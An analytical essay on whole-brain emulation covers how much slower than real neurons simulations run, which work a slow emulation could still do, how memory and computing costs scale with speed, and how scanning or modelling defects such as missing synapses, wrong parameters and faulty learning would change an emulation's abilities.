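All six ran the circuit at least as fast as living tissue, and the fastest was nearly 23 times faster. So simulated point neurons in a small enough network can run much faster than real neurons.

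Software accounts for some of the progress. SpiNNaker's designers built it for time steps of one millisecond. When a group first ran this circuit on it in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, they had to slow it down twentyfold. Another group later reached real time on SpiNNaker by dividing up the work on synapses differently. But most of the gains across conventional processors, graphics cards and SpiNNaker have followed hardware improvements.

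These factors exclude setup time. The program spent a little over two minutes building the table it used to route spikes before the IPUs could start, and then computed 15 minutes of activity in about 40 seconds. A delay like that would hardly matter for an emulation that ran for years.

Linking many such circuits makes the simulation much slower. The 2025 run by Golosio and colleagues linked 32 patches of macaque visual cortex, each one square millimetre and on its own GPU. It again used point neurons, but k was 15, about 55 times the value for the single circuit on one graphics card. Part of the slowdown came from the larger patches, which had about two and a half times as many synapses each, and from an older type of GPU. Communication between the GPUs probably explains a good part of the rest.

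The macaque network's speed also varied, because its activity fluctuated and more spikes required more computation. Over ten runs with different random starting points, k averaged 15.0 with a standard deviation of 1.7. An emulation on similar software would slow down somewhat whenever its brain became more active.

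## What an emulation slower than a human could do

Suppose an emulation is a faithful copy of a human mind but runs k times slower. It knows what the original knew and reaches the same answers, whether or not a slow mind counts as less intelligent. Its usefulness depends on how long people will wait for those answers and whether the task allows the delay.

An eight-hour working day takes 8k hours of outside time. The table assumes that the computer runs day and night.

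| k | One minute of speech | Eight-hour working day | 1,000 hours of work | Subjective time in one outside year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 minutes | 3.3 days | 14 months | 36.5 days |
| 100 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 33 days | 11 years | 3.7 days |
| 1,000 | 16 hours 40 minutes | 333 days | 114 years | 8.8 hours |
| 10,000 | 7 days | 9.1 years | 1,140 years | 53 minutes |

A person working full time needs about six months to do 1,000 hours of work. The table's figure of 14 months at k = 10 leaves out rest, but a faithful copy of a person gets tired, sleeps and wants time off. If the program simulates all of that, the work takes ten times as long as it would take the person, or about five years.

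Slowness also limits how an emulation can acquire skills. A generic emulation, which has nobody's memories, would need an education, and 18 subjective years of childhood and school take 180 years at k = 10. In *The Age of Em*, a book about a society of emulated workers, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) points out that owners could train one emulation and copy it many times. Copying spreads the cost of training but doesn't shorten the delay. A slow emulation would therefore be useful to people alive today only if the scan preserved skills somebody already had.

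### Work that can wait

Slowness matters least for work that needs little contact with the outside world and has no deadline. *The Temporal Singularity* (Spigler, 2018), a paper about simulated societies that run faster than the outside world, names mathematics, computer science and philosophy as fields that may not need frequent outside data. These fields also suit a slow emulation, because a theorem does not change while someone is working on it. An emulation at k = 100 would take 11 years to find a proof that takes a person six months of full-time work. The proof would be just as valid, although someone else may have found it by then.

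A slow emulation would struggle to keep up with its field. Suppose a specialist spends four hours a week reading new work. For an emulation at k = 10, ten weeks' worth of new papers would appear in each subjective week. Reading them would take 40 hours, a full working week, and leave no time for its own research. A programmer or a tax lawyer could not skip this reading, though a mathematician can ignore most new papers for years. A career of 40 subjective years would also span four centuries, and few occupations have lasted that long in recognisable form.

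An emulation that runs k times slower than a person takes less than k times as long on jobs that involve waiting for machines. Suppose an engineer designs a part with 10 hours of thinking and 90 hours of computer calculations. The calculations run on ordinary computers at their usual speed, so an emulation of the engineer needs 10k + 90 hours. At k = 10 that is 190 hours, less than twice the engineer's 100. At k = 1,000 it is 10,090 hours, and the calculations take up less than 1% of that time.

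Laboratory science has long waits too. An emulation at k = 1,000 would experience the three weeks a cell culture takes to grow as half an hour. Spigler proposes that simulated researchers alternate between theory inside the simulation and experiments that people or robots carry out for them outside. A fast society would spend most of its time waiting for the results, whereas a slow emulation's assistants would spend most of their time waiting for instructions.

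### Work with other people

Even a fairly small slowdown would prevent conversation at normal speed. To an emulation running ten times slower than a human, an hour-long meeting would seem to last six minutes, and the speech would sound ten times too fast. Adjusting the speed of recordings would let the two sides understand each other, but the person would wait 100 seconds for each ten-second reply.

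Written correspondence tolerates a greater slowdown. An email that takes the emulation 15 subjective minutes to read and answer would get a reply after two and a half hours at k = 10, about a day at k = 100, and more than ten days at k = 1,000. Fifty such exchanges would take about seven weeks at k = 100 and 17 months at k = 1,000. In a negotiation at k = 10, the other side would have ten hours to think for every hour the emulation experienced.

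Emulations that run at the same speed don't have this problem with one another. A company of a thousand emulations at k = 100 could hold meetings, train newcomers and settle quarrels as a human company does, in a virtual office that runs at their pace. For its human customers, each of the company's eight-hour workdays would last 33 days. Hanson expects emulations to cluster at a few standard speeds for this reason, each about eight times the speed below it.

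### Work paced by the physical world

A slow emulation cannot delay events that need a quick response. A driver at 30 metres per second who takes 1.5 seconds to notice a hazard and brake travels 45 metres before the car starts to slow. An emulation of that driver at k = 10 would travel 450 metres. An emulation of a surgeon who can find and clamp a bleeding vessel in 20 seconds would take more than three minutes at k = 10, and over half an hour at k = 100. Sandberg and Bostrom expect a shortage of computing power to limit the speed of early emulations.

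A larger body would help a little. Hanson observes that a fast emulation finds a small body natural to control, because small limbs move quickly. One running a thousand times faster than a person would suit a body a millimetre or two tall. By the same rule, an emulation at k = 10 would suit a robot about 17 metres tall, such as a crane with arms. But gravity would seem ten times stronger to that emulation than it does to a person, because falling objects wouldn't slow down to match its speed, and it would have very little time to correct a stumble.

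Automation could compensate for more of the emulation's slowness. Operators of Mars rovers can't steer them by joystick, because a radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to arrive, so they send a plan and the rover's software avoids the rocks. A slow emulation could direct machines in the same way if it only had to make decisions that can wait. An emulated farmer at k = 100 could spend eight subjective hours during the winter deciding what to plant, and ordinary tractors could do the planting. This works only if the software can handle emergencies without the emulation, which would be too slow to respond.

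### Slowing a virtual world

A virtual body and world impose no such limits because the program can pause them. The brain model computes a short period of activity, such as ten milliseconds, and sends signals to the virtual muscles. The program then advances the body and surroundings by the same ten milliseconds and sends back what the eyes, ears and skin would detect. The brain model takes its next step only when those signals arrive. A cup knocked off a virtual table therefore takes half a subjective second to reach the floor whatever k is, and the emulation is as likely to catch it as it would be at human speed.

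Running the emulation slowly also gives the computer more time to simulate each moment of its virtual world. Sandberg and Bostrom allow for about 30 images a second for convincing vision and roughly a thousand updates a second for convincing touch. At k = 1,000, when the emulation runs a thousand times slower than a human, the computer has 33 seconds to draw each image and one second for each update of touch, so a good desktop computer can run the whole virtual world.

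The Roadmap also recommends the virtual world as the most convenient place for the emulation to interact with the real one. Operators can place a letter on the emulation's virtual desk, or give it a virtual control panel that works a real machine. The letter causes no trouble, but the control panel brings back the mismatch in speed because the machine keeps moving between the emulation's glances.

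A simulated world slowed to match the emulation contains only what its builders put into it. An emulated surgeon could practise an operation there at a comfortable pace, and an engineer could test a bridge whose physics is well understood. But neither could learn how a new drug affects the liver unless someone had already found out and programmed it in.

### Saving, pausing and resetting

A slow emulation still has the advantages of being software. Sandberg and Bostrom use "exoself", a term from the novelist Greg Egan, for the system that runs the brain, body and world models, divides computing power among them and keeps backups. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to save a complete copy of themselves at least every five subjective minutes. At k = 100, the storage system would have more than eight hours to write each copy.

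An operator can stop the emulation between two time steps, store its state, and continue a year later on another computer. The emulation would notice only that the date had changed. An owner can therefore run an emulation in real time for short periods even if its average speed is much lower. Suppose a computer can run one emulation in real time, and ten emulations take turns on it for an hour each. Each would run a tenth of the time, so its average k would be 10, but during its own hour it could hold an ordinary conversation or attend a meeting. An emulation that runs continuously at k = 10 gets the same number of subjective hours but is always too slow to do either. Hanson similarly notes that emulations could change speed by moving to different hardware. Neither method helps if no available computer can run the emulation in real time even briefly.

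An operator can deal with an emulation's fatigue by resetting it. The operator saves the emulation when it is rested and ready to start work, runs it for eight subjective hours, keeps what it has written, and restores the saved state for the next shift. All of the computer's running time then goes to work by an emulation that started its shift rested. A person works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, while an emulation running k times slower than a person works 8,760/k subjective hours. The two totals are equal at about k = 4.4, so an emulation about four times slower than a person could do as many hours of work in a year.

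An emulation that is reset after each shift forgets what it did and learned during that shift. It can read its own notes, but if that takes an hour, it loses an eighth of its working time, and it never gets better at the job through practice. Resetting suits tasks that fit into one shift, such as marking exams or checking a contract. It is a poor way to work on a long mathematical problem, because much of what a mathematician learns from a failed attempt is difficult to write down. Hanson calls copies that work for a short time and then end or retire "spurs". He expects them to do most of the work in his imagined society, often on tasks of about an hour, and to cut costs by a factor of two or three compared with workers who also need sleep and leisure.

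### Whether copies make up for lost speed

If one slow emulation is not enough, its owners can run many. Suppose a project takes one worker W hours, and a share s of it is serial, meaning that each step needs the result of the one before. N copies can divide the rest equally. If they need no extra time to coordinate, the outside time is

T = k · W · (s + (1 − s)/N).

Suppose a project would take one person 1,000 hours, and one-fifth of the work has to be done serially. If 100 copies of an emulation running at one-tenth human speed (k = 10) did it instead, the serial part would take 2,000 hours of outside time and the rest, divided among the copies, would take 80. The total would be 2,080 hours, about twice as long as the person would need.

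More copies would hardly help, because they can reduce only the 80 hours. As N grows without limit, T approaches kWs. The copies can beat the person only if kWs is less than W, so k must be less than 1/s, which is 5 in this example. As k rises toward that limit, the number of copies needed grows slowly at first and then very steeply.

| k | Fewest copies that match one person (s = 0.2) |
|---|---|
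| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 16 |
| 4.5 | 36 |
| 4.9 | 196 |
| 5 or more | No number is enough |

The limit is much higher for work that divides easily. Searching an archive might take one person 10,000 hours, with only 1% of the work serial. At k = 10, a single emulation would need 100,000 hours, but a hundred copies would finish in about 2,000, a fifth of the person's time. With enough copies, emulations could finish before the person at any k below 100.

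Comparing many emulations with one person makes the emulations look more useful than they are, since employers can also hire teams. A team of N people takes W · (s + (1 − s)/N) hours, and the same number of emulations always takes k times as long. Ten people would finish the 1,000-hour project in 280 hours. Even unlimited copies would need at least 200 · k hours, so they could finish sooner than the ten people only if k is below 1.4. Copies compensate for low speed mainly where too few people have the right skill to form a team.

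Rest affects how many weeks the project takes. A person who works 40 hours a week takes 25 weeks to work 1,000 hours. If the 100 copies at k = 10 keep similar hours, their 2,080 hours take a year. If operators reset them so that they work around the clock, they finish in just over 12 weeks, before the person does. A week has 168 hours, 4.2 times as many as the person works, so continuous work raises the limit on k from 5 to 21. But the limit comes from the serial part of the project, where each step builds on the last, and resetting damages that part most.

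In the formula, a hundred copies also count as a hundred useful colleagues. Copies of one person need little introduction to each other, but they have the same education and habits, so at first many of them will try the same idea. They can catch one another's slips, though probably not a misconception they all share. Spigler suggests giving simulated agents individual differences so that they approach a problem differently. Scanning several people would achieve that, but each person would need a separate scan.

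A fixed amount of computing power is better used to run a few emulations quickly than many slowly, if the hardware permits it. Spigler describes the choice as 100 agents in real time or 10 agents at ten times that speed. A computer that can run 100 copies at k = 10 has enough arithmetic for 10 copies in real time, and those would finish the 1,000-hour project in 280 hours instead of 2,080. The divisible part takes 80 hours either way, because both groups do the same total amount of thinking per outside hour, but the serial part falls from 2,000 hours to 200. More copies are the better choice only when the work has almost no serial part or when the links between processors keep a single emulation from running any faster.

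### What slow running costs

Computing an hour of thought takes the same number of operations at any speed. Memory is different, because the emulation occupies it for as long as the hour takes. If C is the cost of the computing for one subjective hour and M is the cost of holding the emulation in memory for one outside hour, then

cost per subjective hour ≈ C + k · M.

Suppose C is $1,000 and M is $1. An hour of thought then costs $1,010 at k = 10, $2,000 at k = 1,000 and $11,000 at k = 10,000, so by this formula slowing the emulation never makes an hour of thought cheaper. The owner's bill per outside hour does fall, from $101 to $2 to $1.10, because the emulation thinks less in each outside hour. Once k passes C/M, which is 1,000 here, most of the bill is for memory, and slowing down further saves less than $1 per outside hour.

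*Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) describes how Hanson estimated the speed of the slowest emulations, using cost estimates from AI Impacts, the research group Grace wrote for. He reasoned that the slowest speed worth choosing is about where computing and memory cost the same. His results ranged from a millionth of human speed (k = 10⁶) to a hundred-trillionth (k = 10¹⁴), with a middle estimate of a ten-billionth (k = 10¹⁰). At the middle estimate, one subjective second takes 317 years, and an emulation that had run since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year.

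AI Impacts' *Cost of human-level information storage* gives the kind of prices such a calculation needs. It assumes that a brain holds 10 to 100 terabytes, which would cost $300 to $3,000 to store, or $0.007 to $0.07 an hour if the hardware lasts five years. It puts the computing at $4,700 to $170,000 an hour, based on how quickly computers pass data between their parts. These prices make C/M between about 70,000 and 20 million. Other estimates of the computing cost run from $3 to $1 trillion an hour. The lowest of them would reduce C/M to between about 40 and 400, so the slowest sensible speed could be anywhere from moderately slow to almost stopped.

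The type of storage matters more than the uncertainty about computing. AI Impacts assumes $30 per terabyte, which is a price for bulk storage, but a running emulation needs its state in fast memory. If that state fills 2 petabytes, the middle of the 2025 estimate for a human brain, and each GPU has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, holding the emulation takes 25,000 GPUs. At about 10¹⁵ operations a second each, they have a combined peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPS, while the emulation needs about 10¹⁹ to run at human speed. They could therefore run it at k = 0.4 if the program used them perfectly, or at k = 40 if it achieved only 1% of their peak. An owner who ran it at k = 1,000 would still have to pay for all 25,000 GPUs, which would be mostly idle.

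Running directly from disk would avoid that expense but make the emulation extremely slow. If the program has to read one petabyte for every tenth of a millisecond of brain activity, and the disks together deliver 10 terabytes a second, each step takes 100 seconds and k is a million. That slowdown is at the fast end of Hanson's range.

The price of bulk storage is the right one to use for an emulation that spends most of its time paused. An owner could load it into fast memory, run it in real time for a day, and put it back on disk for a thousand years. Its average speed would be extremely low, and nearly all of its memory cost would be for disks. Hanson's very slow speeds are therefore more plausible as averages that include long pauses than as the speed of a mind that runs continuously.

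Grace and Hanson also rely on the ratio of computing prices to storage prices staying roughly constant. In the Roadmap, memory per dollar improves tenfold every 4.8 years, while processing per dollar improves tenfold every 3.7 to 6.4 years, depending on the type of computer. Over 20 years, C/M would fall about 17-fold if processing improved at the fastest rate and rise about 11-fold if it improved at the slowest. Either change is small compared with a range that spans a factor of a hundred million.

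Running an emulation slowly does make communication between its processors easier. Sandberg and Bostrom calculate that a real-time emulation should keep its processors within 300 kilometres of each other, because the fastest nerve signals cross the brain in about a millisecond and light travels 300 kilometres in that time. This limit grows in proportion to the slowdown. For an emulation running 100 times slower than real time, it exceeds the distance between any two places on Earth, even for signals in optical fibre, which travel about a third slower than light in empty space. The links also have proportionally longer to carry the same data. A slow emulation could therefore use spare computers in several countries, although it would still need enough memory among them.

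### Hanson's society of many speeds

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson treats the speed of emulated people, or "ems", as mostly a matter of choice and money. He assumes that ems are cheap and markets are competitive. A "kilo-em" runs a thousand times faster than a person, and a "milli-em" runs a thousand times slower (k = 1,000). He expects the cost of running an em to be proportional to its speed, from at least a million times slower than a human to at least a million times faster. In the chapter *Scales*, he attributes this to the brain's parallel design, which lets a program gain speed by spreading the neurons over more processors. Below human speed, the claim also requires very cheap memory, an assumption that fails in the GPU example for ems that run continuously.

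Most ems in Hanson's book run at about a thousand times human speed. Managers and programmers run faster, because one fast mind can coordinate many tasks that would otherwise need a team and meetings. Slower ems do fewer tasks and do them better. Even in a society built around emulation, Hanson expects every working em to run faster than a milli-em, which runs at a thousandth of human speed (k = 1,000).

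The very slow ems are mostly retired. Hanson thinks minds become inflexible after a few subjective centuries and can't compete with younger ones, but running them slowly in retirement costs very little. His blog post *The Ghosts Of Em* compares these retirees to ghosts. Other ems can talk to them with some trouble, but the retirees respond slowly, have little influence and may be visible only to those who ask to see them. Their long lives are also less secure than they appear, because a retiree at k = 1,000 who hopes for another subjective century needs the computer, its owners and the surrounding civilisation to last for 100,000 years.

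## How defects in an emulation would change its abilities

A slow but faithful emulation gives the same answers as the original, only later, whereas a defective one may give worse answers, or none, however fast it runs. The abilities a defective emulation keeps depend on what went wrong in the copying.

### High-fidelity, distorted and generic emulations

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom classifies emulations by how much of the original brain survives. A high-fidelity emulation keeps all of the brain's knowledge, skills, capacities and values. A distorted emulation can do most of the same intellectual work, but some of its dispositions are markedly unlike a human's. A generic emulation has none of the adult's learning, and Bostrom compares it to an infant. An emulation can be both generic and distorted. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a guide to the book, also mentions a cruder copy that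 can do some human tasks but is otherwise alien.

If the original is a lawyer, a high-fidelity emulation of her could take over her open cases. A distorted one might draft contracts as well as she did but feel no reluctance to mislead a judge. A firm could give it work that somebody else reviews but would be unwise to let it advise clients alone. A generic emulation would not know any law and might not know a language.

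The neuroscientist Henry Markram expected a computer model of the human brain to start out roughly this untaught. In Live Science's *5 Questions for the Man Who Plans to Build a Brain*, he says the model would still have to learn to sense, act and make decisions in a virtual world. He says it would "learn in slow motion", even on a supercomputer that does 10¹⁸ calculations a second.

### Errors in the wiring

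Missed connections are the defect most likely to erase particular memories. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) note that manual proofreading suggests the map of the fruit fly larva's brain is missing some synapses. They argue that similar omissions in a person's emulation could have effects resembling retrograde amnesia, the loss of memories formed before an injury. The damage would depend on how the errors are distributed and how redundantly the brain stores information.

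A network that the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982 shows how redundancy can protect memories. It has N simple on-off neurons, all connected to one another, and stores P memories in the strengths of those connections. When the network recalls one memory, each neuron adds up its inputs. The contributions from that memory all push the same way, so their total grows in proportion to N. The other memories push in random directions and partly cancel, so their total grows only as √(NP). If a random share d of the connections is missing, the ratio of signal to interference becomes

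√((1 − d) · N / P).

The table applies this to a network of 1,000 neurons that holds 100 memories. It shows how many neurons switch to the wrong state at the first update when the network starts in the correct pattern.

| Connections missing | Signal divided by interference | Neurons wrong, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 0.8 |
| 10% | 3.00 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 2.24 | 13 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 159 |

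Losing a tenth of the connections does little harm, lowering the signal-to-noise ratio by about 5%. Adding 10% more connections at random, as strong as the real ones, lowers it by about the same amount. But neurons in the wrong state send wrong signals at the next update, so errors can spread, and a network close to its storage limit can fail abruptly.

The brain may tolerate defects less well than Hopfield's network, which spreads every memory over all its connections. A real memory might depend on far fewer synapses. Scanning errors also tend to occur in clusters. If the software loses track of an axon near the cell body, the model neuron loses every synapse beyond the break, perhaps thousands. If it fuses two neurons, signals meant for one reach the targets of both. Two maps that each miss 1% of the synapses could therefore produce emulations of very different quality.

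Builders short of money would be tempted to accept such errors rather than pay to correct them. Schons reports that the Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and proofreading would cost billions.

### Properties that modellers have to guess

Even a correct wiring diagram leaves out much of the chemistry that determines how neurons respond, so modellers would have to fill the gaps with typical values. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* explains that every neuron may be unique in principle, because each has its own arrangement of ion channels. Modellers hope that neurons fall into types, so that measurements of a few cells can stand in for the rest.

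If the typical value used for a whole type of neuron or synapse is wrong, the error is systematic and does not average out. Suppose a neuron receives 100 units of excitation and 95 of inhibition, a net input of 5. If all inhibition is 5% too weak, the neuron receives only 95 × 0.95 = 90.25 units of it, and the net input nearly doubles to 9.75. Across the whole brain, such an error could cause something like an epileptic seizure. Modellers would notice a seizure and adjust the model, but a smaller imbalance might only make the emulation more impulsive or easier to distract.

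Using typical values instead of measured ones is worse for memory. If synapses hold what a person knows, a model that gives every synapse of a type the same strength would be a generic emulation without that person's knowledge, even if the scan found every connection.

Neuroscientists are not certain that synapses hold the knowledge. In *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019) find that the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses but that conclusive evidence is still missing. For *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed neuroscientists and received 312 responses, 230 of them complete. Thirty-three respondents were specialists in the physical traces of memory, and the others had contributed to a computational neuroscience conference.

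About 70% of survey respondents agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in neural connections and their strengths, rather than molecular details. The next question was about an animal's brain preserved perfectly with chemicals and cold, which stop all activity but keep the structure.

| Claim | Median probability |
|---|---|
| The preserved brain holds enough information to decode at least some long-term memories | 41% |
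| Its structure, plus recordings from other animals of the species, would be enough for an emulation with the original's long-term memory behaviour | 40% |
| The same, if researchers had also recorded the cells of that particular brain | 62% |

The first median is misleading because the answers clustered around 10% and 75%, with few close to 50%. The memory specialists' median was 30%, compared with 50% for the others, but in such a small group that difference could be due to chance.

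These are opinions about what is possible in theory, and 7% to 12% of the people Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues contacted responded. The answers still give some measure of how much neuroscientists disagree, and many take seriously the possibility that a perfect structural scan would miss what the person knew. Most respondents also thought that reading a memory would require measuring the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules, which electron microscopy mostly does not show. If they are right, an emulation made from electron microscope images alone would probably have amnesia.

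### An emulation that cannot learn

A model with fixed synapses would have a different kind of amnesia. It might remember everything up to the scan and nothing afterwards. The closest human case is that of Henry Molaison, whose surgeon removed the inner part of each temporal lobe in 1953 to treat his epilepsy. He lost some memories from the years before the operation and could form almost no lasting memories afterwards. His IQ remained above average, and he could hold a conversation as long as nothing distracted him.

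Molaison could still learn motor skills, which an emulation with fixed synapses could not do. Over several days he became better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although he did not remember having practised. The emulation would stay as clumsy in an unfamiliar virtual body as it was on the first day.

Such an emulation could work only on problems small enough to hold in its ongoing activity. Notes would help it less than they help most people, because it could read one page and act on it, but by the tenth page it might have forgotten the first. The emulations described earlier, which owners reset after each eight-hour shift, can still remember in the afternoon what happened that morning.

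Faulty plasticity could be worse than none. If a learning rule strengthened synapses by an extra 0.1% every subjective hour, they would be 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 times too strong after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. The emulation might pass every test on its first day and be incoherent two months later. Linssen and Koene raise this possibility when they discuss who should be liable if running an emulation for a long time at too low a fidelity damages it.

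### Missing chemistry

Delirium caused by an infection, a drug or a salt imbalance in the blood can leave a lucid person unable to follow a sentence or say what month it is. When doctors treat the cause, the person often recovers within days, with old memories and skills intact. Most of the brain's wiring must therefore have survived, and the failure lay largely in the chemistry that governs how it operates. An emulation with the wrong levels of neuromodulators might be in a similar state permanently.

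A defective emulation might also do nothing at all. In 1969 the neurologist Oliver Sacks began giving levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, to patients who had been nearly motionless for decades after a form of encephalitis. Some soon walked and talked, though for many the benefit faded or the drug caused severe side effects. They had kept these abilities but could not use them without enough dopamine. Someone testing an emulation in this condition could easily conclude that the scan had failed.

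Smaller chemical differences may affect ability too. Linssen and Koene cite a common variant of the COMT gene, which codes for an enzyme that breaks down dopamine in the front of the brain. The variant is associated with better working memory, but reported effects of single genes like this have often shrunk or vanished in larger samples. They also cite stronger evidence from studies of more than 200,000 people, which found hundreds of locations in the genome associated with intelligence, each with a tiny effect. By analogy, a modeller who omits a hundred apparently negligible mechanisms may omit something important.

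The effect of leaving out glia, the brain's support cells, is harder to predict. Zanichelli and colleagues list their functional importance as poorly understood. Glia clear away used neurotransmitter and help keep the fluid around neurons stable, and an emulation could reproduce both effects by holding transmitter levels and the fluid's composition at normal values. If glia also take part in learning, as some neuroscientists think, an emulation simplified in this way would lose some of its ability to learn.

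A model could similarly supply hormones at a constant healthy level, since people with an underactive thyroid often think sluggishly until they take the missing hormone. The model would lose the daily and monthly changes in hormone levels, which probably matter more to mood and sleep than to skills such as algebra. Some omissions might be improvements. Linssen and Koene suggest that the limited supply of oxygen from the blood may not be worth copying.

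### Coarse time steps and rounded numbers

Some defects come from the way the computer runs the model. Suppose two neurons should fire 0.6 milliseconds apart, but the program advances in steps of one millisecond. Both spikes may land in the same step, so a third neuron receives them together and may fire when it should have stayed silent. Linssen and Koene note that overly long steps can make a network's neurons fire in false synchrony, and that the effect fades as the steps get shorter.

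Shorter time steps need more computation, so cutting the step from 1 millisecond to 0.1 could raise an emulation's k from 100 to 1,000. Someone with a slow computer may have to choose between an emulation that is slower than necessary and one that thinks less well than its original. The same choice arises when modellers merge a neuron's compartments. Errors grow gradually as the number of compartments falls, and there is no established rule for how many are enough.

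Rounding can damage learning in particular. Some models store each synapse's strength in 8 bits, which allows 256 values spaced about 0.4% of the full range apart. If an experience should strengthen the synapse by 0.1% of the range, the program rounds the change to zero, so even a thousand repetitions leave the synapse unchanged. Programmers could avoid this by rounding up at random about a quarter of the time, which would make the changes right on average. But they would have to notice the problem first, and an emulation that remembers its past perfectly and learns only from dramatic events might not look broken for some time.

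### Poor senses and a poor body

A crude virtual body would limit an emulation's ability to act and communicate more than its ability to think. After a stroke in 1995, the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby could move little but his left eyelid, but he dictated a book by blinking as an assistant recited the alphabet. An emulation with blurred vision and clumsy hands would do badly as a surgeon or a pianist, but it could still plan, write and calculate as long as its input was rich enough to prevent the effects of sensory deprivation.

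Bauby had spent a lifetime learning from the world before his stroke, and an emulation of an adult would have the same advantage. A generic emulation, however, would have to learn what words like "heavy" and "behind" mean through the body it was given, so the quality of that body would affect how well it learned.

### What brain damage reveals about imperfect copies

The most encouraging human evidence comes from hemispherectomy, an operation in which surgeons remove or disconnect one half of the brain, usually in a child with severe epilepsy. Most of these children have one weak hand and lose half their field of view. Many learn to walk, talk and read, and some grow up with ordinary intelligence. Others have serious intellectual disabilities, often because of the disease that made the operation necessary. A brain can evidently lose very many neurons and still support general intelligence.

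A brain can compensate for some damage by reorganising. In a young child, the right hemisphere can take over language from the left, but an adult who suddenly loses much of the left hemisphere to a stroke often never speaks normally again. An emulation of an adult would be more like the stroke patient than the child, and if its model lacked plasticity, it would recover even less than the patient does.

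Local brain injuries can impair one ability and leave others intact. Some people who can barely understand or produce a sentence after a stroke can still do arithmetic. Others see clearly but no longer recognise faces. An emulation with a local defect might likewise be nearly useless for one job and unimpaired in another.

A defective emulation might do well on intelligence tests but make poor practical decisions, as a patient known as EVR did. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described how he had changed after surgeons removed a tumour and damaged tissue from the front of his brain. He still scored well above average on intelligence tests, but he could not hold a job, lost his savings in a bad business venture and sometimes spent hours deciding where to eat. An employer who chose an emulation by its test scores could miss similar defects.

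None of these patients had the kind of damage that copying is most likely to cause. A stroke or surgery destroys one region and leaves the rest nearly untouched, whereas a wrong synapse model would affect every region slightly. Alzheimer's disease may be a closer comparison, because it removes synapses across much of the cortex, and the severity of the dementia correlates fairly closely with synapse loss. But it also kills neurons, so we can't infer from it how many missing synapses an otherwise healthy network would tolerate. Linssen and Koene also warn that low-quality emulations could have mental disorders not found in nature, which we couldn't predict from any patient.

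### Small errors in long tasks

Even a slight rise in the rate of mistakes can ruin long work. If an emulation fails at each step with probability p, the failures are independent, and nobody corrects them, the chance of completing n steps without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose the original person fails once in 10,000 steps and a slightly defective copy once in 1,000.

| Steps in the task | Original (0.01% per step) | Copy (0.1% per step) |
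|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 36.8% | Less than 0.01% |

The emulation is almost impossible to tell apart from the original person on a ten-step puzzle, but it usually fails at a thousand-step project that the original usually completes.

The formula understates the chance of success in real work, because people notice and fix many of their mistakes. If the copy catches and repairs 90% of its errors, its uncorrected failure rate falls to 0.01% and its chance of finishing a thousand steps rises to about 90%. Checking more often also reduces the work lost to each failure. At the original failure rate of 0.1%, a copy that can detect a failure only at the end and must then start again needs 2.7 attempts on average, or about 2,700 steps. If it can check after every hundred steps and redo only the faulty part, it needs about 1,100.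 At one step per subjective minute and k = 100, the task takes 189 days in the first case and 77 in the second.

Repeating a task to correct errors works only if somebody can recognise a wrong answer. Software can check a formal proof line by line, but no program can confirm that a legal strategy was wise. The errors also have to vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose three workers each answer a question wrongly 10% of the time and go with the majority. If their errors are independent, and two wrong workers would give the same wrong answer, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If they are copies with the same defect, they may all fail on the same questions, in which case voting doesn't reduce the error rate. A defect can also affect an emulation's judgement of its own work. An emulation that overlooks the word "not" when it reads a contract will probably overlook it again when it checks.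 An emulation of a different person, or an ordinary person, would make a better reviewer.

### Finding and repairing defects in a slow emulation

Extra time makes up for slowness completely if the task can wait, but it makes up for only some defects. An emulation with a poor working memory can write down its intermediate results. One that has lost part of its training can study again, if it can still learn. A hundred subjective hours of study would take about 14 months at k = 100. Study won't help an emulation whose plasticity doesn't work, and it can't restore a lost memory that nobody else shares and no document records.

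A defect has to be found before it can be repaired, and Linssen and Koene recommend a large battery of tests for this, some of spiking activity and some of behaviour. The behavioural tests include solving mazes, recalling which letter appeared several places back in a sequence, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. The emulation's scores should match the original's even where those were poor, so a dyslexic person's emulation should be dyslexic. Reaction times should match too, but testers would have to measure a slow emulation's in subjective time.

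The original person would need to take the tests before the scan. Linssen and Koene expect the move to a computer to itself change people's goals and personality, so they suggest testing the emulation straight afterwards, before such changes obscure the technical defects. They regard passing even a comprehensive battery of tests as necessary but not sufficient evidence of fidelity.

Rare errors take much longer to measure. As a rule of thumb, it takes about 3/p steps without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below p. For a rate of 0.01%, that is 30,000 steps, or 500 hours at one step a minute. The table compares this with a four-hour battery of tests and with the 1,000 hours in which the faulty learning rule nearly triples the strength of synapses.

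| k | Four-hour test battery | 30,000 steps | 1,000 hours of drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 hours | 3 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 10 | 40 hours | 7 months | 14 months |
| 100 | 17 days | 5.7 years | 11 years |
| 1,000 | 5.5 months | 57 years | 114 years |

Copies can share some of this testing. A hundred copies at k = 100 could each do 300 of the 30,000 steps and finish in three weeks. They could not shorten the wait for a slow drift to appear, because each copy has to run for the full 1,000 hours. Engineers might run the learning rule faster on a small piece of the network, but they would miss any fault that appears only when the whole brain runs together.

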